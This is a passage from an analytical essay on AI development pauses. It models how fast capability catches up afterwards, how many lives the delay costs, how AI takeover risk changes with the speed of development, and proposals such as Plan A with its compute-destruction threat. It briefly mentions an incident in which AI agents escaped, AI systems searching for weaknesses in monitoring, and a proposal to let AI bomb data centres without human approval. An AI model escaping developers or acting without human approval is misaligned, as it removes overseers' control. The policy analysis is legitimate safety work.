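Even those assistants could not start an intelligence explosion during a full pause, because developers could not use better algorithms to build more capable models. Without a pause, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better models still do not improve algorithm research enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves. To do so, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, and they roughly estimate that it makes research 9 per cent more productive.

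### How much research a pause could save up

Under a cap on the largest runs, the continuation share for algorithms is probably at least 0.8 in the first few years, since nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute went to work other than its largest runs. Under a pause that allows only small experiments, a share between a quarter and a half seems plausible. Barnett's count supports a half, while the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues fall in the middle of the range. If every chip must be used to serve customers, the share for training methods falls close to zero, although engineers can still develop ideas on paper.

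We can add this to Gan's model by treating unused methods as research that the laboratory has already done when the pause ends. With a continuation share of 0.65 for compute, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays reaching the final level by 7.4 months if the laboratory does no research during the pause. The delay falls to 6.1 months if it does a quarter of the research it would otherwise have done, and to 4.6 months if it does half.

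Making existing models cheaper to run would also help, even under the strictest rule. Reinforcement learning requires running a model on tasks many times, so cutting the cost of running models for customers also makes this kind of training cheaper later.

### Data saved for later

Companies train models on records of how people use them, on synthetic data written by other models, and on training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. All three can accumulate without a large training run, so a cap on the largest runs would hardly slow their growth.

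A full pause might speed up the collection of usage logs. If a company had been using half its compute for research and moved that half to serving customers, it would collect logs twice as fast, provided customers used all of it. OpenAI alone has around a billion users.

The AI Futures Project says one of the biggest weaknesses of a rule reserving all compute for customers is that companies can prepare data in advance. If they know when a pause will begin, they can generate synthetic data beforehand and keep it for the restart. They could also get around the rule while it was in force. Another company could pay to use a developer's model as an ordinary customer, have it attempt thousands of tasks, grade the results and sell them back to the developer. An auditor would see chips serving an outside customer, even though the work was meant to prepare the next model.

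To prevent this under a minimum allocation for customers, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or other records from serving customers. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies. But if the training ban ended with the pause, companies could save this data and train on it on the first day after the restart. Preventing that would require a rule that they delete the data or not use it after the restart.

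The value of such a stockpile is hard to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues note that a lack of good data could hold back capabilities, but also that most algorithmic progress may help developers get more from the data they have. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web-text datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the best new dataset was credited with a tenfold gain. For comparison, OpenAI's compute has recently grown by more than a factor of three in one year.

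Some data also loses value, because a stronger model has less to learn from a weaker model's solutions. Other data cannot be made in advance. The technique in Epoch AI's test depends on the model's own mistakes, which do not exist until its training begins.

Training environments may keep their value better, because a difficult task with a reliable grader can help train several generations of models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, cites high-quality environments as an example of a bottleneck that developers recognised only once it mattered. Software engineers can write environments without much compute, so a limit on chips would not stop the work. During a long pause, however, companies that sell environments would lose most of their customers, since few developers would pay for tasks they could not use for years.

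## How much of the lost benefit catch-up can return

How much people lose from a delay depends on what advanced AI would do for them. Bostrom expects large benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A later operation may be safer, but the patient may die while waiting.

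He then looks for the best date to launch such a system, given that safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe while people keep dying of other causes. Catch-up affects this choice because it shortens the delay from a pause.

### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If the final capability level in Gan's model ended all these deaths on the day it arrived, each month of residual delay would mean just over five million more deaths. This is an upper bound, since no technology could prevent every death, let alone immediately. The totals below use the delays worked out earlier for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff.

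| Compute growth during the pause | Residual delay (months) | Deaths, upper bound (millions) | Deaths that catch-up prevents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 62 | 0 |
| Half the usual rate | 8.4 | 43 | 19 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 of the usual rate | 6.8 to 7.8 | 35 to 40 | 22 to 27 |
| Full | 5.2 | 27 | 35 |

The third row is the most plausible for a full one-year pause, so catch-up might prevent between 35 and 43 per cent of the deaths. About 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. Compute would probably grow more slowly over such a period, in which case catch-up would prevent only about 20 to 70 million of those deaths.

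All these figures shrink in proportion if AI can prevent only some deaths. They also apply only if the launch succeeds. If the launch had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of lives lost to a 5.2-month delay would fall from 27 million to about 22 million, because in that 20 per cent of cases nobody would live to receive the treatments.

Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a pause that caused a 5.2-month delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about a third of a percentage point. Without catch-up, the pause would have to lower that probability by about 0.8 points.

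Even some opponents of a pause accept this kind of comparison. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die who might otherwise have been saved. At Bostrom's daily figure, about 620 million people would die over ten years, still far more than the 80 million lives that a one-point cut would save in expectation. But Barnett also doubts that delay would lower the risk much.

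### What catch-up cannot return

People who die during the residual delay gain nothing from faster progress afterwards. On the forum LessWrong, some readers of Bostrom's paper suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

Catch-up also cannot return the benefits that better models would have provided during the pause. The first improvement on the Automated Coder arrives the full 12 months late. If it could prevent a tenth of all deaths, and the final level could prevent the rest, the upper bound would rise from 27 million to about 30 million. Patients who survived the wait would still have spent longer in pain, and workers would have missed a year of higher incomes.

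Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide. If he is right, the loss from missing those systems is mostly not a loss of life. But extra chips do not shorten trials or build factories, so a drug that an intermediate model would have discovered can remain nearly a year late even after AI capabilities have caught up. Matthew Barnett gives the example of MRI scanners. More medical research in 1925 could not have made them widespread, because they also depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium.

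### When waiting is worthwhile

In Bostrom's basic model, people can launch a superintelligent system at any time. Before the launch, everyone has the same constant risk of death, set so that people live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, the risk drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Safety research reduces the probability of failure by a fixed percentage each year.

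It is worth waiting as long as the risk of catastrophe falls faster than people lose their chance of a longer life by dying. Rearranged, his formula for the best launch date is

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the probability that a launch on that date kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces p. The yearly risk of death is m₀ (1/40) before a launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The left side is how much the risk of catastrophe falls each year. On the right, m₀ × (1 − p) is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The m₁ term is a small correction for the life people enjoy while they wait.

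For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105. Waiting initially reduces the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year, at a cost of 1.9 points. The yearly reduction and the cost become equal after eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Bostrom gives these waits for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
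|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer.

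The results depend on how people value a longer life. In the eight-month example, the best wait becomes 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If extra years also matter less to someone who already expects many, the best wait rises again to 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

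The assumed death rate also calls for caution, because it makes the basic model greatly overstate the loss from a short wait. A yearly risk of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are decades from old age, so relatively few would die during a short delay. If we put the actual death rate of just under 0.8 per cent into the formula, the best wait in the same example rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we allow for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages.

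### The best pause with catch-up

In Bostrom's model, every month of waiting delays the launch by a month, because the system is already finished. A pause at the start of the takeoff costs less, since catch-up recovers part of it. If f is the extra delay caused by one more month of pause, the condition becomes

r × p = f × [m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁]

When f is smaller, less benefit is lost by waiting, so it is worth continuing the pause until the risk is lower. In Gan's model with full compute growth, f starts at about 0.35 and rises towards 1 as the pause gets longer.

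We calculated the best pause for the same example, assuming an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year. The initial risk is the risk at the final level if there is no pause.

| Assumption | Best pause (months) | Delay of the launch (months) | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 8 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Catch-up, and every month of pause adds a month of safety progress | 32 | 18 | 15.1% |
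| Catch-up, and safety progress depends only on the launch date | 17 | 8 | 18.6% |

The 32-month pause is the most favourable case for an early pause. It leaves out the safety research that people would have done in the 14 months that catch-up cuts from the takeoff. If a month of safety research has the same value at every stage, losing those months cancels out much of the gain, and the best launch date is the same as without catch-up. Developers would still have to pause for 17 months to delay the launch by eight months. If the later months are worth much more, as Bostrom expects, the smaller loss from waiting is no reason to pause early.

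Slower compute growth lengthens the launch delay but shortens the best pause only slightly. At half the usual growth rate, if every month of the pause counts in full, the best pause is 31 months and delays the launch by 22.5 months instead of 18.

When the best pause is long, catch-up hardly changes its length. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and every month of pause counts in full, the best pause lasts about 9.4 years with or without catch-up, because its final months delay the launch by almost their full length. Catch-up still shortens the wait by up to 18 months, which saves as many as 93 million lives by the upper-bound count, but the saving is about the same whether the pause lasts nine years or ten.

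### Pausing once the system exists

Catch-up helps least with the late pause before release that Bostrom favours, because little or no capability is left to catch up. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause that begins one month before the final level is reached delays that level by 11.5 months. If the pause begins once the system is complete, it delays the release by the full 12 months, which could mean up to 62 million more deaths. Chips that accumulated during the pause could run more copies of the system afterwards, which might speed up medical research, but they would not bring the release forward.

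In Bostrom's illustrative scenarios for such a pause, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 per cent a year for another year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. If the system existed today with a risk of 20 per cent, the best pause would last 1.3 years, the length of the two fastest periods combined.

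Suppose a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the risk by a tenth and, with catch-up, delays the final level by only 5.2 months. At Bostrom's rates, a late pause would achieve the same cut in about one month during the first fast period, or 4.4 months during the second. The early pause causes less delay only after both periods are over, when another cut of a tenth would take one to two years. Catch-up therefore does not overturn his preference for a late pause, provided that his guesses about the rates of safety research, which nobody has measured, are roughly right.

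He also finds that speeding up development to reach the late pause sooner can be worthwhile. In a scenario where AGI would normally arrive in five years with an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This assumes developers would stop after building it, when the commercial and military rewards for continuing would be greatest.

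Better medicine during a pause would weaken the case for haste. In the scenario where AGI already exists, the best late pause for a system with a 50 per cent risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. Existing AI models might help, although Bostrom does not expect large medical advances soon.

### Whose lives count, and who decides

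Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom criticises him for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers might act on it. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

Replying to similar objections on LessWrong, Bostrom said he does not endorse this perspective as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

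One commenter tested how much this choice matters by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. In the eight-month example, the best wait then grew to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. In Gan's model, catch-up could recover at most a year and a half of such a wait. So someone with even this modest concern for future people has much less reason to base a decision on catch-up.

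Matthew Barnett defends the focus on people alive today by arguing that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over millions of years, and that if AI systems destroyed humanity, their own civilisation might still spread through space. Many people would find little consolation in the second point. But anyone who shares his focus on people alive today has good reason to care about the tens of millions of lives that catch-up might save.

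The risks and benefits also fall on different people. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people can wait more safely. By his figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a yearly risk of death of about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, so a 5.2-month delay would add at most a 0.035 per cent chance of missing the benefits. For a terminally ill patient, the same delay could remove any chance of a cure. Without catch-up, the delay would be seven months longer, which could do the same to many others.

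Haggstrom objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, and Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't solve the problem of consent.

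Another commenter suspected that only billionaires would receive the life-extending treatments. If only a tenth of humanity had access to them, the upper bound for a 5.2-month delay would fall from 27 million lives to fewer than three million, assuming people with and without access died at the same rate. The other nine tenths would still share the risk of catastrophe.

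## Whether a faster restart raises the total risk

Catch-up after a one-year pause could save up to 35 million lives. But if the fast restart raised the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point, it would cause 40 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, which would outweigh the gain. Whether catch-up raises the risk depends on how the danger of AI changes with the speed of development.

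### State hazard and step hazard

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, the danger of remaining in a vulnerable state, from step risk, the danger of passing through a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk, because the total risk grows for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Its example of step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, which would cause a single spike in danger.

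Gan applies the distinction to the takeoff period, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. The longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Together they give

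hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability and v is the speed at which it rises. h(F) is the state hazard of a model at level F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose an AI model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and stays at the frontier for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 per cent. If developers work twice as fast and replace the model after six months, the probability is about 6 per cent. Now suppose the step to the next AI model has a hazard of 0.05. In Gan's model, that hazard is the same whether the step takes a month or a year.

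Without safety knowledge, we can therefore add up the danger by capability level instead of by month:

H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed appears only in the state term. In this model, a faster restart lowers state hazard and leaves step hazard as it was.

### When speed itself adds danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress shortens the time a civilisation spends at each risky level of technology, so it can lower the total risk, provided that technology eventually makes the world safe.

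In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the hazard per month proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). A laboratory moving at speed v takes time 1/v to gain one unit of capability, so the step hazard of that unit is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

| Exponent ζ | Step hazard of the same advance at double speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 41% higher |
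| 2 | 100% higher |

With an exponent of 1, each step carries the same risk however quickly developers take it. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his models of AI risk, as does Gan. With an exponent above 1, going faster makes each step more dangerous. Belrose fears that developers will have no time to correct one model before the next arrives, which implies an exponent above 1. Davidson estimates a 25-fold speed-up if Plan A collapses in 2033, and at that speed an exponent of 1.5 would make each step five times as dangerous.

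The December 2025 version, as quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business publication 2PM, states that faster growth raises the risk of the transition if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. The safest speed may then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM treats this as a case against slowing down, but a safest speed above zero can still be slower than the current one.

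Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as societies grow richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. If governments set safety policy well, this effect can make faster growth safer even when the exponent is somewhat above 1. The effect seems a weak defence of a fast restart, because a restart might take months, while in their simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard begins to fall only after about a century of growth.

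The result also depends on safety measures covering many risks at once, as wastewater monitoring does for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the result does not apply to safety equipment that every laboratory must have. Testing AI models is more like equipping each laboratory, since evaluators must examine each new model separately.

They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. It assumes that safety measures improve over time, whatever the state of technology, and that technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Civilisation then has a chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes inevitable above a certain rate. Laws and international agreements may be safety measures of this kind, because extra chips do little to speed up legislation or negotiations.

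### A pause in which safety research learns nothing

Gan calculates how the timing of a pause alone changes the total risk, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The scenario assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, split equally between state hazard and step hazard. Both rise steeply with capability, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability is above the halfway level.

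During a 12-month pause at the start, the laboratory spends an extra year with the Automated Coder. That model's state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so the wait adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after the restart the laboratory spends less time at every later level, which subtracts 0.201. The step hazard stays the same because the frontier advances by the same amount. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent.

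By this calculation, overhang lowers the risk, contrary to the usual worry. The laboratory spends 12 more months with its weakest model and 6.8 fewer months with the stronger and more dangerous ones, so a pause would make the takeoff safer even if nobody learned anything during it.

A pause that starts too late has no benefit. By month 12.8, the state hazard of the current model is nearly ten times as high as at the start, and a year of waiting adds as much danger as the faster restart removes. A pause that begins at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, a pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 percentage points, but starting one any time before month 30 still reduces the risk.

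A slowdown does worse than an early pause when research yields no new knowledge. Gan considers capping capability research at 7.7 per cent of compute, which stretches the takeoff to 30 months. The laboratory then spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

The result for the early pause depends on several assumptions, including that compute keeps growing. At a continuation share of 0.65, which is plausible for a one-year pause, we calculate that the probability falls by 2.7 points instead of 4.7. If compute stops growing, there is no catch-up and the probability rises by 0.7 points.

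State hazard must also rise with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to operate, the pause would add 5.2 months of exposure, the residual delay at the final level. The danger must also end when the frontier reaches that level. Gan assumes this because such an AI, if people still control it, could help make its successors safe. If it remained dangerous to operate, reaching it sooner would not end the danger.

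The most important assumption for the overhang debate is that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart could add risk if step hazard rose more steeply.

### If step hazard grows with the square of speed

At normal speed, a level might have a state hazard of 0.1 and a step hazard of 0.1, for a total of 0.2. At double speed, the laboratory spends half as long there, so the state hazard falls to 0.05. If the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, it doubles for half as many months, so the step hazard for the level stays at 0.1 and the total falls to 0.15. If the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed, it quadruples for half as many months, so the step hazard for the level doubles to 0.2 and the total rises to 0.25.

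We applied the same rule to Gan's scenario, scaled so that a full-speed takeoff without a pause still has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The exponents are illustrative, not measured. The table shows the probability of catastrophe for pauses at the start, with full compute growth and no safety learning.

| Length of pause (months) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
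| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 12 | 70.3% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| 24 | 65.4% | 75.5% | 85.4% |
| 60 | 58.8% | 93.7% | over 99.9% |

After a 12-month pause, the faster restart lowers total risk if the exponent is below about 1.64 and raises it if the exponent is higher. That threshold falls to just under 1.5 for a 24-month pause and about 1.2 for a 60-month pause. Misjudging the effect of a short pause is fairly safe, because the probability changes by only a few points either way. The stakes are much higher for a 60-month pause with full compute growth, because the restart is so fast that even a slight tendency for speed to make each step more dangerous outweighs the shorter exposure.

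The result also depends on how the danger is split between the two kinds of hazard, which Gan assumes are equal. With an exponent of 2, a 12-month pause would still lower the risk if state hazard made up more than about 62 per cent of the danger. If nearly all the danger came from training new models, any exponent above 1 would make the fast restart more dangerous than no pause.

Even with an exponent of 1, catch-up reduces only state hazard, so in Gan's scenario no restart, however fast, could bring the probability below 50 per cent without some progress in safety research.

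### When safety research makes progress

People usually propose a pause to give researchers time to work on safety. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual 5 per cent share of compute reduces every later hazard by 8.3 per cent. Gan bases this figure on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which thought the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause without compute growth and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same reduction.

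If the laboratory also moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, it learns roughly 2.2 times as fast. The gain is modest for an 11-fold increase in safety compute because extra compute has diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since people learn by studying models already in use.

Gan reports that a 12-month pause of this kind at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if the laboratory then follows its original path exactly a year late. If it instead resumes at full speed with its extra chips, the probability is about 20 per cent. The table extends this comparison. The figures are our own calculations, except for the results just given, the 40 per cent that Gan used as an input, and the no-learning case above.

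| Safety research during the 12-month pause | No catch-up | Full catch-up, exponent 1 | Full catch-up, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing, then or later | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Continues at its usual rate | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Also gets the compute freed by the pause | 15% | 20% | 24% |

If safety research is effective enough, catch-up raises the total risk even if speed does not make any single step more dangerous. A faster takeoff means fewer months with dangerous models, but it also leaves researchers less time to prepare for them. In this scenario, the lost research time matters more if a month of safety research removes more than about 2.5 per cent of later hazard.

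So people who want a pause because they think safety research is productive should also want to prevent catch-up. Those who think safety research achieves very little have more reason to welcome catch-up, unless they also believe that speed makes each step more dangerous. But in every case where research works, a one-year pause with full catch-up is still much safer than no pause.

Gan's basic scenario may overstate the harm from catch-up, because extra chips speed up capability research but not safety research, which depends on its share of the laboratory's compute rather than the amount. Gan also tests a version in which safety research benefits from the amount. In that version, a pause at the best date, with extra safety research and a fast restart afterwards, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 68 percentage points instead of 55.

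That is the best of ten versions Gan tests. In the worst version, safety research is a quarter as productive as in the basic scenario, and the pause lowers the probability by 21 points. The slowdown rule also looks much better when safety research is effective. It lowers the probability by 59 points in the basic scenario if part of the freed compute goes to safety.

None of this carries over easily to a five-year pause. At the faster rate of learning, five years of research would reduce every later hazard about 70,000-fold. That figure assumes researchers could keep learning from the same model at a constant rate for all five years, which is hard to believe.

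### Early learning or time with the newest models

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to learn is at the start, because knowledge gained then protects against everything that follows. The value of one more month of pause, followed by the original path, is

value = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, with research at its usual rate, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value then falls as less danger remains to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 15.9 an extra month of pause does more harm than good.

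This conflicts with the view of Bostrom and others that safety research is most productive with the newest models. Gan tests that view by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. In a separate test, Gan assumes that half of the knowledge gained on the first model is useless by the last one. The figures are for a 12-month pause with extra safety research and no catch-up afterwards.

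| Productivity at the end (start = 1) | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to begin | Catastrophe, if the pause begins at once | Catastrophe, if it begins at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause lowers the risk only if later research is more productive and earlier findings also become less useful as models get stronger. Even then, pausing at month 9 leaves the risk only three points lower than pausing at the start. The loss of earlier findings matters far more than the timing, because it roughly doubles the risk that remains after an immediate pause. Whether methods developed on today's models will work on much stronger ones is therefore a more important question than exactly when to pause.

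A fast restart, by contrast, reduces the time with the newest models without restoring any of it. If research becomes three times as productive and early knowledge keeps its value, we calculate that full catch-up raises the remaining risk from 15 per cent to about 23 per cent. In the basic scenario, full catch-up raises the risk from 15 to 20 per cent. The need for time with the newest models is therefore a stronger reason to restart slowly than to pause late.

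### How much anyone knows about these risks

Nobody has measured how the risk of an AI catastrophe changes with the speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a mathematical form for this relationship and say that some of the questions it raises "can only be answered empirically". Gan likewise says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 show that models can cause harm while developers are still testing them, but not whether doubling the speed of development would change the number of such incidents per new model.

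The 75 per cent figure is also a judgment, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites much lower estimates. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and median estimates for extremely bad outcomes in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they can't be used directly as the risk of a full-speed takeoff.

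A lower starting risk changes the size of the effects but not their direction. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, a 12-month pause without learning would lower it by 2.7 percentage points with an exponent of 1 and raise it by 1.8 with an exponent of 2. If it were 5 per cent, the pause would lower it by 0.6 points with an exponent of 1 and raise it by 0.4 with an exponent of 2.

The starting risk affects whether catch-up is worth having. The table compares the expected deaths that catch-up adds by raising the risk with the lives it could save by shortening the delay. It assumes the 12-month pause with extra safety research, an exponent of 1, and a catastrophe that would kill everyone. It counts only people alive today and uses the upper bound of 35 million for the lives saved.

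| Full-speed probability of catastrophe | Risk after the pause, no catch-up | Risk after the pause, full catch-up | Expected deaths added by catch-up (millions) | Lives saved by the shorter delay, at most (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14.8% | 20.3% | 440 | 35 |
| 25% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 110 | 35 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 40 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 20 | 35 |

On these assumptions, catch-up causes more deaths than it prevents if the full-speed risk is above roughly 10 per cent. If advanced AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. A higher exponent would lower it further, while less productive safety research could raise or remove it.

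## Whether the overhang can be limited or released slowly

To avoid an abrupt restart, governments could try to keep chips from piling up during a pause, or they could control how quickly developers put them to use afterwards. The main proposals differ on both points.

| Design | Chips during the pause | New methods | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grow under joint US-Chinese control | Published, with dangerous ones banned | Planned restart in 2040 |
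| Hardware freeze | Stay fixed | Come into use slowly | Capabilities rise gradually throughout |
| 2025 draft agreement | Tracked and monitored, but not banned | Frontier research banned | When governments judge it safe |
| Minimum share for customers | Grow and serve customers | Slow down or stop | When the government lowers the minimum |

### How Plan A would work

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, deliberately lets chips accumulate. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of Plan A, explains that the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more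 than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them.

In the scenario, companies in the early 2030s train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling and use those systems to work on safety until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, add that countries limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute allowances.

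The plan raises capabilities mainly through hardware because this may make AI easier to understand. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in written steps, which people can read and check. If they had less, they might have to get the same ability from smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read. Davidson, who criticises the plan on other points, calls this advantage "a big deal".

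The planners don't want the pause to last much longer than a decade or two, because they expect the agreement to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to train in secret.

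### The threat to destroy compute

The plan's safeguard against a sudden restart is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country finds that the other has broken the agreement, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres. The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI alone.

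If both countries carried out the threat, most of the hardware overhang would disappear. Each would keep only a reserve equal to the compute it had before the agreement. For the world as a whole, that is about a ten-thousandth of the 2040 total. A takeoff would then last roughly as long as it would have in 2030, apart from the effect of better methods.

In Forethought's essay on the plan, Davidson doubts that countries could detect a breach in time. On his speed-up estimates, a three-day delay would use up a fifth of the time available in 2033 and more than all of it in 2040. Even if the response came halfway through, the cheater could already have copied its new models and methods elsewhere and would start the next race with a large lead. A cheater could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should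 have safeguards that block such work, though he admits that people need to study these weaknesses to fix them.

Destroying the data centres might take too long as well. The cheater could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the other country's military and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore keep each country's forces well away from its own data centres. A third AI power would make cheating harder to stop. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country alone could stop Europe from cheating, and China and Europe could cheat together.

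He worries most that a government would choose not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China would spare American data centres because the United States would retaliate against China's, but Plan A needs China to attack anyway. The destruction would also leave China worse placed in the race that followed, with about a tenth as much compute as the United States, compared with more than half before the breach.

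The damage would be enormous. If the cheater can quickly build more data centres, the chip factories and the robots that build them must be destroyed too. By then they would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had not signed the agreement, and who was less worried about AI takeover, might well hesitate for the few days that mattered. To address this, Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

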